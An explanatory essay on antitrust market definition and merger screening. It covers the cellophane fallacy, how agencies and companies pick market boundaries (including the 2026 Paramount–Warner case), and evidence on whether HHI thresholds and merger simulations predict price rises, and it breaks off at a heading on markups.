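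In a monopoly case, the court usually has to decide whether the firm already has power, so it cannot assume that the current price is competitive. White (2007), in *Market Power and Market Definition in Monopolization Cases*, makes an exception for lawsuits that try to stop a practice before it begins. In those lawsuits, as in merger cases, the court has to decide whether power will grow, and the ordinary merger test can answer that question.

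White thinks careless language makes the mistake more likely. Economists and judges often describe monopoly power as the ability to "raise" prices, but a monopolist can truthfully reply that it would lose money by raising its price further. He prefers to describe monopoly power as the ability to maintain a high price.

Some monopoly cases avoid the problem. Nelson points out that a court need not settle the market's exact boundary when the firm has a small share of even the narrowest plausible market.

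### Starting from a competitive price

The obvious way to avoid the fallacy is to start the test from an estimate of the competitive price, which the American agencies allow. Nelson objects that a court which knew the competitive price could compare it with the actual price and would not need to define a market.

This objection, which resembles Kaplow's circularity argument, is less damaging if the estimate is rough, because a rough estimate can be good enough to define the market but too imprecise to measure power. In the example, any starting price between $20 and about $57 leads to the same market, but the implied overcharge ranges from $40 down to about $3.

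It is harder to decide which costs a competitive price should cover. The firm in the example may also have fixed costs, as a software company does. If these were $1,600, its best price would still be $60, but it would only break even. If other firms could freely enter with similar products, it would be an ordinary competitor, and an analyst who took $20 as the competitive price would wrongly conclude that it had a monopoly.

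White's argument that monopoly cases lack a sound method rests largely on firms such as coffee shops. A coffee shop, like a monopolist, charges more than marginal cost and would earn less if it raised its price further. Either may respond when other sellers change their prices. The arrival of small competitors may not distinguish them either, because a monopolist's high price can attract a few. The monopolist should earn higher profits, but since the early 1980s many economists have doubted that company accounts measure such profits reliably.

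When firms sell the same product in many local markets, prices in the markets with more competitors can provide a benchmark for the others. White gives cement, retailing and airline routes as examples. Du Pont and Sylvania sold cellophane nationally, so the government had no comparable market with five or six sellers.

White concludes that monopoly cases, like merger cases before 1982, have no agreed method and produce erratic results. He repeated the complaint in 2022, after the government had sued Google and Facebook. An agreed method may be difficult to develop. The merger test is workable partly because everyone can observe the current price, whereas a monopoly case often needs a price that nobody has charged.

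### Asking about the excluded rival

Nelson and White have proposed a way to avoid drawing the market when a firm stands accused of excluding a rival. A court would proceed in two steps:

1. It would estimate how much the rival would have sold without the exclusion.
2. It would ask whether those sales would have led the accused firm to charge a significantly lower price for a lasting period.

Suppose the rival in the example would have sold 10 units at any price. The monopolist would then face a demand of 90 − P, and its most profitable price would be $55, a reduction of 8.3 percent. With a threshold of 5 percent, the court would find that the exclusion had harmed buyers without having to decide what else they might have bought.

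The Court could also have asked whether cellophane would have been cheaper without the limit that du Pont set in its 1933 licence to Sylvania. Until 1945, Sylvania had to pay a prohibitive royalty if it made more than 20 percent of the two companies' moisture-proof cellophane. The majority noted that Sylvania never exceeded that share, but Sylvania might have done so without the penalty.

The proposal can miss a powerful firm that excludes a small rival. If the rival would have sold only 4 units, the monopolist would have charged $58, or 3.3 percent less. The monopolist would therefore pass a 5 percent test while charging almost three times its marginal cost. The proposal can also catch firms that antitrust law should leave alone, such as a coffee shop that stops its departing manager from opening another one nearby, so White wants a minimum size for defendants. Both steps depend on events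 that did not happen, and the court may have little evidence about a rival that barely got started.

A profitable price increase can also be misleading evidence of market power. When du Pont's return on cellophane fell in 1947, the company raised the price by 7 percent and its earnings improved. Warren took this as a sign of power, and it does resemble the hypothetical monopolist test carried out in practice. But the trial court had found that du Pont's costs were rising. In the example, if the monopolist's unit cost rose from $20 to $28.40, it would raise its price by 7 percent, from $60 to $64.20, and earn more than if it stayed at $60. Competitive firms would also raise their prices if their costs rose, so the episode does little to show whether du Pont was a monopolist or a competitive firm.

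### Prices below the competitive level

The opposite error, known as the reverse cellophane fallacy, can occur when the current price is too low, for example because of a subsidy, a regulator's cap, a price war or a firm's decision to lose money while it builds a customer base. Econ One's *The Economics Behind the Cellophane Fallacy* lists it among the modern refinements of the original fallacy.

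Suppose a new courier company charges $15 for a delivery that costs it $20, with its investors covering the loss. Established couriers charge $20 for an equally good service. The new company could raise its price by 5 percent, to $15.75, and keep nearly all its customers. If the test starts at $15, the company's service therefore looks like a separate market, and the company has all of it. But it would lose its customers if it charged more than $20, so it cannot hold its price above the competitive level. Starting the test at $20 would bring the other couriers into the market.

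Both errors are especially likely in predatory pricing cases. A firm's price may be below the competitive level while it is driving out a rival and above that level afterwards, so the market can appear wider once the rival has gone.

### What would settle a disputed case

The best evidence would come from a change in the number of sellers that was unrelated to demand or costs. Such a change was possible in cellophane. Olin Industries had tried for 15 years to make cellophane and spent about $1 million before giving up in 1944. After the government sued, du Pont decided to let Olin into the industry to reduce the risk that a court would find du Pont had a monopoly.

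If cellophane's price had then fallen substantially, after allowing for changes in costs, waxed paper and glassine could not have been keeping it at the competitive level. An unchanged price would have been harder to interpret, because it would have been consistent both with the Court's view and with three sellers avoiding undercutting one another. A court would want to know whether the sellers' profits remained high after all costs, including research, and whether other firms could still enter the market.

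Without such an event, a company's own planning documents may be the best guide, particularly those it wrote before it had a reason to argue about markets. In 1950 du Pont reviewed its competitive prospects and mentioned other cellophane and other transparent films, but not glassine or waxed paper. It had almost 70 percent of that market. The review supports Warren's view more than the majority's, and it is stronger evidence because du Pont was already defending the lawsuit and had reason to name more competitors. The majority nevertheless deferred to the trial judge's findings about competition, and the government had the burden of proving a monopoly.

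## How companies and agencies choose market boundaries to suit their case

Du Pont's 1950 review was useful because the company had written it to plan its business. Much of the evidence about market boundaries comes from people with a stake in the outcome. The lawyers who propose a boundary know which one would win their case, and the companies whose shares are in question supply many of the documents and sales figures. Jonathan Baker has written that market definition has decided more American antitrust cases than any other substantive issue.

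### Narrow and wide markets in retail mergers

Agencies usually argue for a narrow market, in which the merging companies have large shares, and the companies argue for a wide one. As with Alcoa's aluminium, the two sides usually disagree about what to count rather than about the arithmetic.

| Merger | Agency's market | Companies' market | Court's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staples–Office Depot, 1997 | Office supplies sold by superstores (45 to 100 percent in 42 cities) | All office supplies (5.5 percent) | Agency's |
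| Whole Foods–Wild Oats, 2007 | Organic supermarkets (100 percent in 18 cities) | All supermarkets | Companies', until an appeal |
| Staples–Office Depot, 2016 | Supplies for large businesses, without ink and toner (79 percent) | The same, with ink, toner and cleaning products | Agency's |
| Tapestry–Capri, 2024 | "Accessible luxury" handbags (about 59 percent) | All handbags | Agency's |
| Kroger–Albertsons, 2024 | Supermarkets, including Walmart's largest shops | Also Costco, Aldi, dollar stores and online grocers | Agency's |

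The FTC had a reason to leave ink and toner out of its market in the second Staples case, though the choice looked convenient because its 1997 market had included toner cartridges. By 2016 many large businesses bought ink and toner under separate contracts for managing their printers, and the judge agreed that competition for those products worked differently.

In the Whole Foods case, the appeals court thought that "core customers", who particularly wanted an organic supermarket, might form a market even if other shoppers would go elsewhere. But a supermarket charges everyone the same price, so if enough other shoppers would leave after a price rise, they protect the core customers too. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, saw no evidence that Whole Foods charged more where it did not face Wild Oats, whereas Staples had charged more where it faced no other superstore. The merger had already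 closed by then, and Whole Foods later settled by agreeing to sell 32 shops and the Wild Oats brand.

People buy groceries near home, so no single market share mattered in the Kroger and Albertsons merger. The FTC's economist also tried a wider market that included warehouse clubs and discounters, and the merger still exceeded the threshold in many places. That is a good answer to any charge that the agency chose the boundary to fit its case. Wohlleben and Bernardini (2025), in *The structural presumption in the 2023 US Merger Guidelines*, report that the companies' economist also disputed the threshold, calling the 2023 levels "unreasonably low" and using the 2010 levels instead, but the judge kept the newer ones.

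### Whether streaming counts

The sale of Warner Bros. Discovery, which owned a film studio, HBO and many cable channels, produced a similar dispute in 2026. Netflix had agreed to buy much of the company in December 2025. According to a critical article in Fortune (2026), its co-chief executive told Congress that Netflix had less than 10 percent of television viewing, "including YouTube and the like". Bloomberg Government's *Warner Bros.-Netflix Deal Gets Antitrust Scrutiny in House* put Netflix and Warner together at more than 30 percent of paid streaming. The lower figure leaves out Warner, but much of the gap probably comes from its broader market, which includes free video and ordinary television.

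Makan Delrahim, chief legal officer of Paramount, the rival bidder for Warner, told Congress in January that Netflix was relying on a "tortured and absurd" market definition, according to MLex's *Paramount lawyer Delrahim calls Netflix bid for Warner 'psychedelic antitrust'* (2026). PYMNTS reports that he also wanted lawmakers to treat the Netflix deal as "presumptively unlawful" because of Netflix's position in subscription streaming.

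Paramount then won the bidding, and in July twelve states sued to stop it from buying Warner Bros. WNYC's *Court ruling freezes Paramount-Warner Bros. merger for now* reports that Paramount now counted Netflix, Apple and Amazon among its competitors, and The Desk (2026) reports that its lawyers accused the states of neglecting streaming. Each time, Delrahim preferred the market boundary that suited his employer, though his two positions do not flatly contradict each other, since Netflix could compete with Paramount even if YouTube does not.

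The State of California's *Complaint* (2026), which the other eleven states joined, proposes three markets.

| Market | Combined share | HHI after merger | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films shown in at least 600 cinemas | Over 27 percent | 2,074 | 359 |
| Expected hits, shown in at least 3,000 cinemas | Over 30 percent | 2,427 | 445 |
| Basic cable channels | Over 27 percent by fees, 34 percent by viewing | 2,007 | 321 |

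The 600-cinema line hardly matters, because films above it earned 98 percent of box office revenue. Leaving out streaming matters much more. If one streaming company had film revenue equal to a tenth of the first market, adding it would reduce the HHI after the merger to

2,074/1.1² + 9.09² ≈ 1,797

The combined share would fall to about 25 percent, so the merger would not meet either test for presuming harm in the 2023 guidelines. The second market is less sensitive to an added company, because including any single one, whatever its size, would leave that index at 1,950 or higher.

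The states leave out streaming because the distributors' direct customers are cinemas, which need new films to show. This is a reasonable starting point, but viewers who stay at home also limit what cinemas can pay. If distributors receive half the ticket price and cinemas pass on any increase in full, a 5 percent rise in distributors' fees adds 2.5 percent to the price of a ticket. Showing a finished film to one more person costs a distributor almost nothing, so the rise is profitable unless it reduces sales by more than 5/105, or 4.8 percent. For sales to fall by more than that, the elasticity of demand for cinema tickets would have to be above about 1.9. In the public version of their complaint, the states assert that too few cinemas would switch, but give no estimate of how viewers would respond.

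The Department of Justice had already reached a different conclusion in June, when it closed its investigation after finding harm unlikely. It rejected the widest market because it thought YouTube and TikTok were poor substitutes for subscription streaming. But it thought harm was unlikely even among blockbusters, since smaller studios such as A24 and Lionsgate had recently had hits. It also warned against relying rigidly on past shares. The Capitol Forum reported that political appointees had curbed the staff's review, but a department official disputed this.

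No court decided whether streaming belonged in the market. When the states asked for a temporary order to stop the merger, Paramount and Warner accepted the states' market definitions for the sake of argument. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), was willing to presume harm from the 27 percent share alone. It also refused to count savings the companies expected in streaming, because those would arise in another market. The choice of market boundary can therefore exclude a merger's benefits as well as the merging companies' competitors.

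The states settled on 21 September. Under the five-year agreement, Paramount must meet quotas for cinema releases and negotiate separately with cable companies over Warner's channels, according to The Business Times' *US judge allows Paramount to close Warner Bros acquisition*. The merger closed on 6 October (Adelstein, Chang and Cummings, 2026, *AGs' Paramount Settlement Reflects States' Growing Influence*).

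### Google's advice to its staff

Companies can also influence the evidence long before a lawsuit. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The evidence included a training presentation in which Google told its search team to avoid the terms "market", "market share" and "dominance". Google also discouraged talk of scale and network effects, and metaphors from war or sport. It left employees to decide which internal chats to keep, and the rest were deleted after 24 hours. Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback" by the company's efforts to avoid a paper trail. He imposed no penalty for the missing chats because a penalty would not have changed his finding on liability.

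Some of this advice has an innocent purpose, because "market" has a technical meaning in antitrust law and a junior manager who boasts of dominating one may know nothing about substitutes. But once staff have learned to avoid a word, its absence from their emails is no longer evidence of anything.

Despite the advice, the court could measure Google's size by counting searches, about 89 percent of which went to Google in 2020. But when the market boundary is in doubt, a court needs to know which rivals a company's managers worry about, and that is harder to learn without frank documents.

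### What companies tell investors

A company may tell investors that it has few close competitors, which they like to hear, and tell a judge that it has many. The FTC sued to stop Tapestry, which owned Coach and Kate Spade, from buying Capri, which owned Michael Kors. According to the FTC, Tapestry itself coined the term "accessible luxury". In court the companies played down that category and stressed how many other handbags people could buy. The judge trusted their earlier business documents more than their executives' testimony.

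Statements to investors are not neutral evidence either, because executives have plenty of room for optimism even though the law punishes them for misleading shareholders about facts. The State of California points out that Warner's chief executive promised more than 20 cinema films for 2024 and the studio released nine. The complaint also quotes Paramount's chief executive as saying that large franchises "are launched in theatres, period". That is good evidence that cinemas are valuable to studios, but little evidence of how many viewers would stay at home if tickets cost more.

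### Selling assets to satisfy the index

Merging companies can also change the shares themselves, by selling shops or brands where they overlap. Suppose a town has four supermarket chains with shares of 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent. The HHI is 2,550, and a merger of the largest and smallest chains would raise it to 3,750. If the merging chains sell the smaller one's shops to a newcomer, and the newcomer keeps all the customers, the HHI returns to 2,550. If the newcomer fails and its customers move to the three remaining chains in proportion to their sales, the HHI rises to about 3,360.

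When Albertsons bought Safeway in 2015, the FTC required the sale of 168 supermarkets. Haggen, a chain with only 18 shops, bought 146 of them. It had to expand ninefold in a few months, into states where few shoppers knew its name, and it filed for bankruptcy that September. Albertsons bought back some of the shops, and in 2016 it took over most of what remained of Haggen.

Hertz sold its discount brand, Advantage, to get approval for buying Dollar Thrifty in 2012. Advantage's new owner still leased many of its cars from Hertz, so it depended on the company it was supposed to compete with, and it was bankrupt within a year.

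These two failures are not typical of divestitures. In 2017 the FTC published a study of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012 and judged that more than 80 percent maintained or restored competition. In the orders it examined most closely, every sale of a complete business succeeded, compared with about 70 percent of sales of selected assets. The FTC was assessing its own work, but the difference makes sense because a buyer of scattered shops also needs warehouses, computer systems and experienced managers, none of which affects the HHI on the day of the sale.

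Kroger and Albertsons offered to sell 579 shops to C&S, a wholesaler that ran 23 supermarkets. The judge doubted that C&S could compete effectively after buying them. Mondaq warns companies against offering such a sale shortly before trial, because that would leave the FTC less time to examine the buyer.

### The case for allowing rival markets

Several market definitions can be valid for the same merger, so companies and agencies can disagree over boundaries without either side being dishonest. An organic grocer can compete closely with another organic grocer and less closely with every supermarket in town. If a merger between the two organic grocers would harm their customers, the agency has good reason to focus on the narrower market.

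The 2010 guidelines of the U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC limited which of these markets an agency could choose. It could not leave out a product while including a more distant substitute. In a merger of two ferry companies, for instance, it could not include the bridge but leave out the railway if more passengers would switch to the railway.

In litigation, each side also has the money and the motive to find mistakes in the other's market definition. The companies in the second Staples case made the FTC explain why it had left out toner, and the agency had an answer. This protection is limited, because most mergers never reach a trial and cases like Paramount's settle first. A judge may also have to choose between two extreme proposals when the best boundary lies between them.

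### Which safeguards worked

The hypothetical monopolist test only partly protects against selective market boundaries, because an agency can still choose the market with the highest shares from among those that pass. The size of the price rise used in the test is also open to argument. In the Whole Foods case, the FTC proposed 1 percent instead of the usual 5 because supermarkets have high sales and low profit margins, and economists on both sides agreed that 1 percent could sometimes be appropriate.

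That choice can decide the result. Let m be the sellers' margin as a fraction of the price, and ε the elasticity of demand for the whole group of products. With straight-line demand, a price rise of t changes profit in proportion to (m + t)(1 − εt), so the most profitable rise is

t = ½ · (1/ε − m)

With a margin of 25 percent and an elasticity of 3.2, the most profitable price increase is 3.1 percent, so the group is a market if the threshold is 1 percent but not if it is 5 percent.

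Ordinary business documents did more to decide the Tapestry case, where the companies had used the category for years before they had a reason to deny it. The Google case suggests that such documents will become less useful as companies learn how courts read them.

Evidence of what buyers and sellers actually did is harder to manipulate. Staples' prices in cities with and without rivals were persuasive because the company had set them to make money. Records of where customers went when a shop closed or a website went down have a similar advantage. Such records played a part in the FTC's unsuccessful case against Meta, which depended on whether TikTok was a competitor. But each side can still choose which closures or outages to study. An agency can reduce the risk of selective choices by fixing its method before it sees the market shares.

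### Testing for bias

Well-known cases cannot show how often lawyers choose a market boundary to get the result they want, because people remember the most blatant examples. Showing that agencies plead narrower markets than companies do would not be enough either, because both could be choosing among valid markets, and agencies bring only the cases in which they expect to find harm.

A more revealing study would collect every case in which a company, agency or expert witness defined the market for the same products twice and had opposite interests the second time. If their definitions changed far more often than the industry did, that would be strong evidence of bias. The study would include the FTC's treatment of toner, although that change has a reasonable explanation.

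Researchers could test statistically whether companies divest just enough to satisfy the index. If they do, many mergers in concentrated markets should raise the HHI by slightly less than the threshold, which was 200 points before the 2023 guidelines and has been 100 since. If the mergers clustered just below each threshold in turn, that would show that companies, or the agencies negotiating with them, were aiming at the number. To find out whether this harmed buyers, researchers would have to compare later prices in those markets with prices after mergers that were never near the threshold. The agencies have many of the necessary figures, but companies submit them in confidence.

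## Whether concentration and simulation predict price rises after mergers

An HHI threshold is useful to buyers only if prices rise more after mergers above it than after mergers below it. Economists test this with merger retrospectives, which are studies of how prices changed after a merger. They have found that mergers that raise the HHI more tend to raise prices more, but for many individual mergers the price change differs from what the HHI would predict.

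### How a retrospective works

Suppose a coffee company buys a rival, and over the next two years its price rises 10 percent, from $5.00 to $5.50 a bag. Higher bean costs may explain some of the increase. If the price of similar coffee that the merger did not affect rose by 6 percent over the same period, the merger probably accounts for the remaining 4 percentage points or so. This assumes that the two prices would have moved together if the companies had stayed separate.

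The hard part is finding a suitable comparison, which economists call a control group. Rival brands face the same bean prices, but they may raise their own prices when the merged firm does. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023), in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, found that in the quarter of mergers with the largest price rises, the merging firms' prices rose by 10 percent and their rivals' by 6.9 percent. Using those rivals as a control group would have put the effect at only about 3 percent. Economists can instead use cities where the merging firms sell very little. But if a merger cuts costs nationally, prices may fall in those cities too, and the measured effect won't include that saving.

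Researchers also see only the mergers that companies propose and agencies allow. If agencies do their job well, they block the most harmful of the mergers that raise the HHI sharply, so those that remain make a large rise look safer than it is. Researchers then tend to pick controversial cases. Orley Ashenfelter and Daniel Hosken did so deliberately in 2010, choosing five consumer-goods mergers that had looked likely to harm competition. Prices rose after four of them, typically by 3 to 7 percent.

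*Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most Might Be the Least Likely* (Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson, 2026) analyses a less obvious effect of companies choosing which mergers to propose. Suppose that equal numbers of possible mergers would bring only market power, only lower costs, both or neither, and that companies propose all except the last kind. Every proposed merger that brings no market power then cuts costs, but only half of those that bring market power do. Concentration will therefore look more harmful among proposed mergers than it would among all possible ones. This matters less to an agency, which only has to judge proposed mergers, than to a researcher who wants to know what concentration by itself does to prices.

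### The fault in comparing markets

An easier method is to compare many markets and check whether prices are higher where the HHI is higher. Economists did this for decades, but the results are a poor guide to how mergers affect prices, because costs and demand affect both the price and the HHI.

Suppose ten remote towns each have two grocers of equal size, and ten cities each have five. The HHI is 5,000 in the towns and 2,000 in the cities. A basket of groceries costs $12 more in the towns, $8 because of transport and $4 because of weaker competition. A simple regression of price on HHI attributes the whole difference to concentration, at 40 cents per 100 points. It would predict that a merger of two grocers in one of the cities, which raises the HHI by 800 points, would add $3.20 to the basket. Counting only the $4 that comes from weaker competition reduces the prediction to $1.07.

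The error can also go the other way. A booming city may have high prices that attract many shops, which makes it look as if competition raises prices. The leading firm may cut its costs, which raises the HHI and lowers the price, as in Demsetz's argument about efficient firms. An economist can correct for transport costs or incomes by adding them to the regression, but only if they are in the data. A retrospective avoids much of the problem because ownership changes on a known date, while the remote town's location stays the same.

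### The rise in the HHI and its level

Nocke and Whinston (2022), in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, ask how much a merger would have to cut the firms' costs to keep the price from rising. The earlier Cournot example gave the answer for firms with 20 and 10 percent of a market. For two equal firms, each with share s, marginal cost has to fall from P(1 − s/ε) to P(1 − 2s/ε), where ε is again the elasticity of market demand. As a fraction of the old cost, the required saving is

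s / (ε − s)

On a scale of 0 to 1, the merger raises the HHI by Δ = 2s². Substituting for s gives

required saving = √(Δ/2) / (ε − √(Δ/2))

The cost saving needed to keep the price from rising does not depend on the level of the HHI. At an elasticity of 1.5, two merging firms with 10 percent each would have to cut their costs by 0.1/1.4, or 7.1 percent, whether the rest of the market belonged to one rival or to eighty. If the saving is just large enough, the price stays the same, so the rivals have no reason to change their output, however many there are.

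Nocke and Whinston also analyze two models in which firms sell different products and compete on price. The table shows how far a merger of equal firms can raise the HHI before it harms buyers. The Cournot column assumes a market elasticity of 1.5, and the other two assume an elasticity of about 5 for each firm's product.

| Cost saving | Cournot | Constant elasticity of substitution | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
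| 1 percent | 4 | 39 | 27 |
| 2 percent | 17 | 129 | 95 |
| 3 percent | 38 | 242 | 187 |
| 5 percent | 102 | 496 | 408 |

An agency that sets its threshold at 100 points in effect assumes that a typical merger saves about 5 percent in the first model, or about 2 percent in the other two. Nocke and Whinston doubt that 5 percent is typical, though they call the evidence meagre. One study they review found no productivity gains at American factories after mergers. In another, on ready-mixed concrete, the acquired plants became about 6 percent more productive, but prices still rose.

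They then tested the idea on beer. Using an existing model of demand for leading brands, they simulated all 390 possible mergers between two of five brewers in 39 local markets. Each extra 100 points of increase in the HHI added 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points to the required saving, depending on the version of the model. An extra 1,000 points in the level of the HHI changed the required saving by less than 0.4 percentage points. If mergers saved 3 percent, almost all those that the 2010 guidelines presumed harmful would have harmed beer drinkers, but so would about two thirds of those in markets with an HHI below 1,500, which the guidelines treated as safe.

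The level of the HHI still matters. If the merger's cost saving is too small, the merged firm cuts its output. A few rivals replace less of that output than many would, so the price rises further. In Cournot's model, then, the rise in the HHI largely determines whether a merger harms buyers, and the number of rivals affects how much. The level may also indicate a risk of collusion, which these calculations leave out.

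### What happened after real mergers

In *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2014), the economist John Kwoka collected published studies of past mergers and found that prices rose by about 7.2 percent on average. He took this as evidence that American merger policy was too lenient. Michael Vita and David Osinski, economists at the FTC, objected that his sample was too small, that it came from too few industries, and that his average didn't give more weight to the more precise results. Kwoka had acknowledged that published studies might over-represent borderline mergers. His average is therefore a poor guide to mergers in general, though it may be a fair one to the mergers that agencies only just allowed.

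To avoid picking only interesting cases, Bhattacharya and colleagues studied every American deal worth more than $280 million between competing makers of packaged consumer goods from 2006 to 2017, provided that stores' checkout data covered the products. This gave them 130 mergers, counting each product market in a deal separately. They used data from the two years before each merger to project each product's price in each city, allowing for seasons and the brand's existing trend, and compared the projection with actual prices over the two years after the merger. In the version published in 2026, the average effect on prices ranged from a fall of 0.6 percent to a rise of 1.0 percent, depending on the method.

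Price changes varied widely around that small average. In the main estimates of the 2024 version, prices fell by at least 2.3 percent after a quarter of the mergers and rose by at least 5.3 percent after another quarter. Each additional 100-point rise in the HHI was associated with a price change half a percentage point higher. That figure increased to about 0.7 percentage points when the researchers corrected for the agencies' tendency to stop the mergers they expected to be worst.

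The evidence on the level of the HHI is mixed. Prices rose less after mergers in more concentrated markets, perhaps because companies proposed such mergers, and agencies allowed them, only when they expected large savings. But when Bhattacharya and colleagues compared cities affected by the same merger, they found that where it raised the HHI by less than 100 points, the merging firms' prices rose 2.3 percentage points more in cities with an HHI above 2,500 than in cities below 1,500. This gives some support to using levels, though the pattern did not appear when they used household purchase records instead.

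Zarek Brot-Goldberg and colleagues studied a larger sample of more than 1,000 American hospital mergers between 2002 and 2020. The FTC acted against 13 of them, while its standard screening tools would have flagged about a fifth. The flagged mergers from 2010 to 2015 raised prices by more than 5 percent on average. The screens were therefore of some use, and the FTC would have had good reason to look harder at many mergers it let through.

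### The thresholds of 1,800 and 100

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the 2010 thresholds of 2,500 and 200, not the lower ones that the 2023 guidelines restored. On average, prices rose by 3.9 percent after mergers above both thresholds and by 1.0 percent after mergers the guidelines treated as safe. The difference was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when they left out mergers in which the companies had sold assets to win approval.

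Price changes varied so much from merger to merger that the two groups overlap heavily. If price changes in each group followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, close to the figure for the whole sample, about 26 percent of the mergers presumed harmful would have lowered prices, and about 25 percent of the "safe" ones would have raised prices by more than 5 percent.

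The closest evidence for the lower threshold of 100 comes from mergers that raised the HHI by between 100 and 200 points. Prices rose about 2 percentage points more after these mergers than after mergers with smaller HHI increases, but the difference could be due to chance. For HHI increases above 200 points, the difference was 4.7 percentage points and much less likely to be due to chance.

Wohlleben and Bernardini compared the thresholds using computer-generated mergers in 30,000 markets, with cost savings of up to 5 percent. They counted a merger as harmless if it lowered the market price and as harmful if it raised the price by at least 2 percent.

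| Rule | Harmless mergers flagged | Harmful mergers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidelines | 14.5 percent | 2.7 percent |
| 2023 guidelines | 53.1 percent | 0.03 percent |
| Rise above 200, at any level | 32.8 percent | None |

The mergers that only the 2023 guidelines flagged raised prices by 1 to 2 percent on average. These error rates make all three rules look more accurate than they would be in practice, because customers in the model who leave a product switch to the others in proportion to their market shares. Shares then fully determine which products are close substitutes, whereas in a real market two small brands may be each other's closest rivals.

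The thresholds of 1,800 and 100 therefore identify mergers with a higher risk of harm, but they do not separate harmful mergers from harmless ones. The evidence is too imprecise to show that 100 points is a better threshold than 150. Lowering the threshold to 100 may also have had little practical effect. Only 85 of the 1,359 in-depth FTC investigations between 1996 and 2011 that Nocke and Whinston cite concerned a rise of 100 to 200 points.

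### How well simulations did

Craig Peters published an early test of merger simulation in 2006. He used pre-merger data from five airline mergers in the 1980s to predict how fares would change on routes that both partners had served, then compared his predictions with the actual changes.

| Merger | Predicted fare rise | Actual fare rise |
|---|---|---|
| TWA–Ozark | 21 percent | 16 percent |
| Northwest–Republic | 20 percent | 7 percent |
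| USAir–Piedmont | 13 percent | 20 percent |
| Delta–Western | 8 percent | 12 percent |
| Continental–People Express | 6 percent | 29 percent |

The average predicted price increase, 13 percent, was fairly close to the actual average of 17 percent. But the merger with the smallest predicted increase had the largest actual one, so the simulations would have been little help in choosing which of the five to block. Peters found that changes in flight schedules and in the number of competing airlines explained little of the error. Most of it came from changes in costs, or from airlines not competing in the way the model assumed. For example, People Express was a discount airline close to bankruptcy, and its fares may have been too low to last. If so, a simulation that inferred its costs from those fares would have used the wrong costs.

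Matthew Weinberg and Daniel Hosken tested simulations of two of the consumer goods mergers that Ashenfelter and Hosken had studied. The predicted price rise was too small for motor oil and too large for breakfast syrup, whose price hardly changed. The predictions also depended on the type of demand curve they assumed, as in the example of the two shoe brands.

Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven had better results with a 2009 merger of painkiller makers in Sweden. The merging firms raised their prices by about 40 percent, and the simulations correctly predicted a large increase. The simulations were less accurate about rivals, some of which raised prices by more than 10 percent. Nathan Miller and Weinberg found evidence of tacit collusion after the brewers Miller and Coors combined their American businesses in 2008. The usual simulation would not predict this, because it assumes that firms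 compete the same way after a merger as before.

The largest test so far, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026), covers 101 mergers in packaged consumer goods. The simulations usually predicted larger price changes than occurred. One possible reason is that agencies allowed some mergers because they expected cost savings that the simulations left out. Even so, full simulations were better at identifying the mergers with large price changes than either the structural presumptions or simpler approximations of a merger's effect. Consistent overestimates would mislead a court that wants to know how much customers will pay, though they matter little to an agency that only wants to rank mergers.

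In 2017 Christopher Garmon checked several screening measures against the price changes that followed 28 hospital mergers. Upward pricing pressure and a related measure, based on how much patients value having a hospital in their insurer's network, were better than concentration at flagging mergers that deserved investigation. Both use information on where patients would go if their hospital were unavailable. Market shares capture this only roughly. But 28 mergers are too few to rank the measures precisely.

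Newer methods may reduce some of these errors. In *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI*, Chiang, Collison and colleagues (2025) use machine learning to make simulation models more flexible. This could help where the usual assumptions about competition are wrong, though flexible models need a lot of data.

### Matching the measure to the decision

The rise in the HHI is probably the best measure for a first look at hundreds of proposed mergers, since agencies can estimate it within days and it has some connection with later prices. Agencies should be wary of exempting a merger just because the HHI's level is low. If they have good records of where customers go, as they often do for hospitals, a measure based on diversion is likely to be more accurate. Simulation is worth the extra work when an agency has to decide which of several suspicious mergers to challenge. None of these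 studies provides a tested threshold for collusion.

Better evidence would have to come largely from the agencies. Before deciding on each merger, they could record the rise in the HHI, the pricing pressure, the simulated price change and the expected cost savings. Two years later they could collect prices for every merger they allowed. Testing all the measures on the same mergers would show how much accuracy an agency gains from the more expensive measures.

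This would still leave out the mergers that agencies block. Deals too small to require reporting could partly fill the gap, because agencies don't review most of them. In a 2023 study of pharmaceutical mergers, Josh Feng and colleagues found larger price changes after deals below the reporting threshold than after those above it. Small deals may differ from large ones in other ways, so the most informative comparison would be between mergers just above and just below the threshold, provided companies had not adjusted their deals to avoid reporting.

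## Whether markups can be measured well enough to replace shares

The Lerner index measures the gap between price and marginal cost, which the other proxies only approximate. Economists have become much better at estimating that gap since the 1980s, and some have published markups for thousands of companies at once. If those figures were reliable, a court could judge a firm's market power by how far its price exceeds its marginal cost instead of by its market share.

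### Two ways to infer marginal cost

One method uses the first two steps of merger simulation. The economist estimates how buyers' purchases respond to price and uses that to infer marginal cost. This requires prices and quantities for each product, price changes not caused by changes in demand, and a correct model of how the firms compete. In the earlier running shoe example, the markup would be 1.67 if the two companies competed and 2.14 if they colluded.

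The other method starts from production and needs no information about buyers. Suppose a bakery sells $100,000 of bread a month and spends $60,000 on flour, energy and wages. If it bought 1 percent more of these inputs, it would spend another $600 and bake, say, 0.9 percent more bread, worth $900 at the current price. The price is therefore 1.5 times marginal cost. In general,

μ = θ · (P·Q) / (w·V)

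where μ is the markup, P·Q is revenue and w·V is spending on the inputs. The output elasticity, θ, is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 percent more of them. It is 0.9 for the bakery.

The formula assumes that the firm minimises its costs, can adjust these inputs freely within the year, and pays a price for them that does not depend on how much it buys. An employer with monopsony power violates the last assumption. If it pays $20 an hour to workers who each add $25 of revenue an hour, and the economist uses labour as the input, the estimated markup will be 25 percent too high because it reflects the employer's power over workers as well as any power over buyers.

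### The estimated rise in American markups

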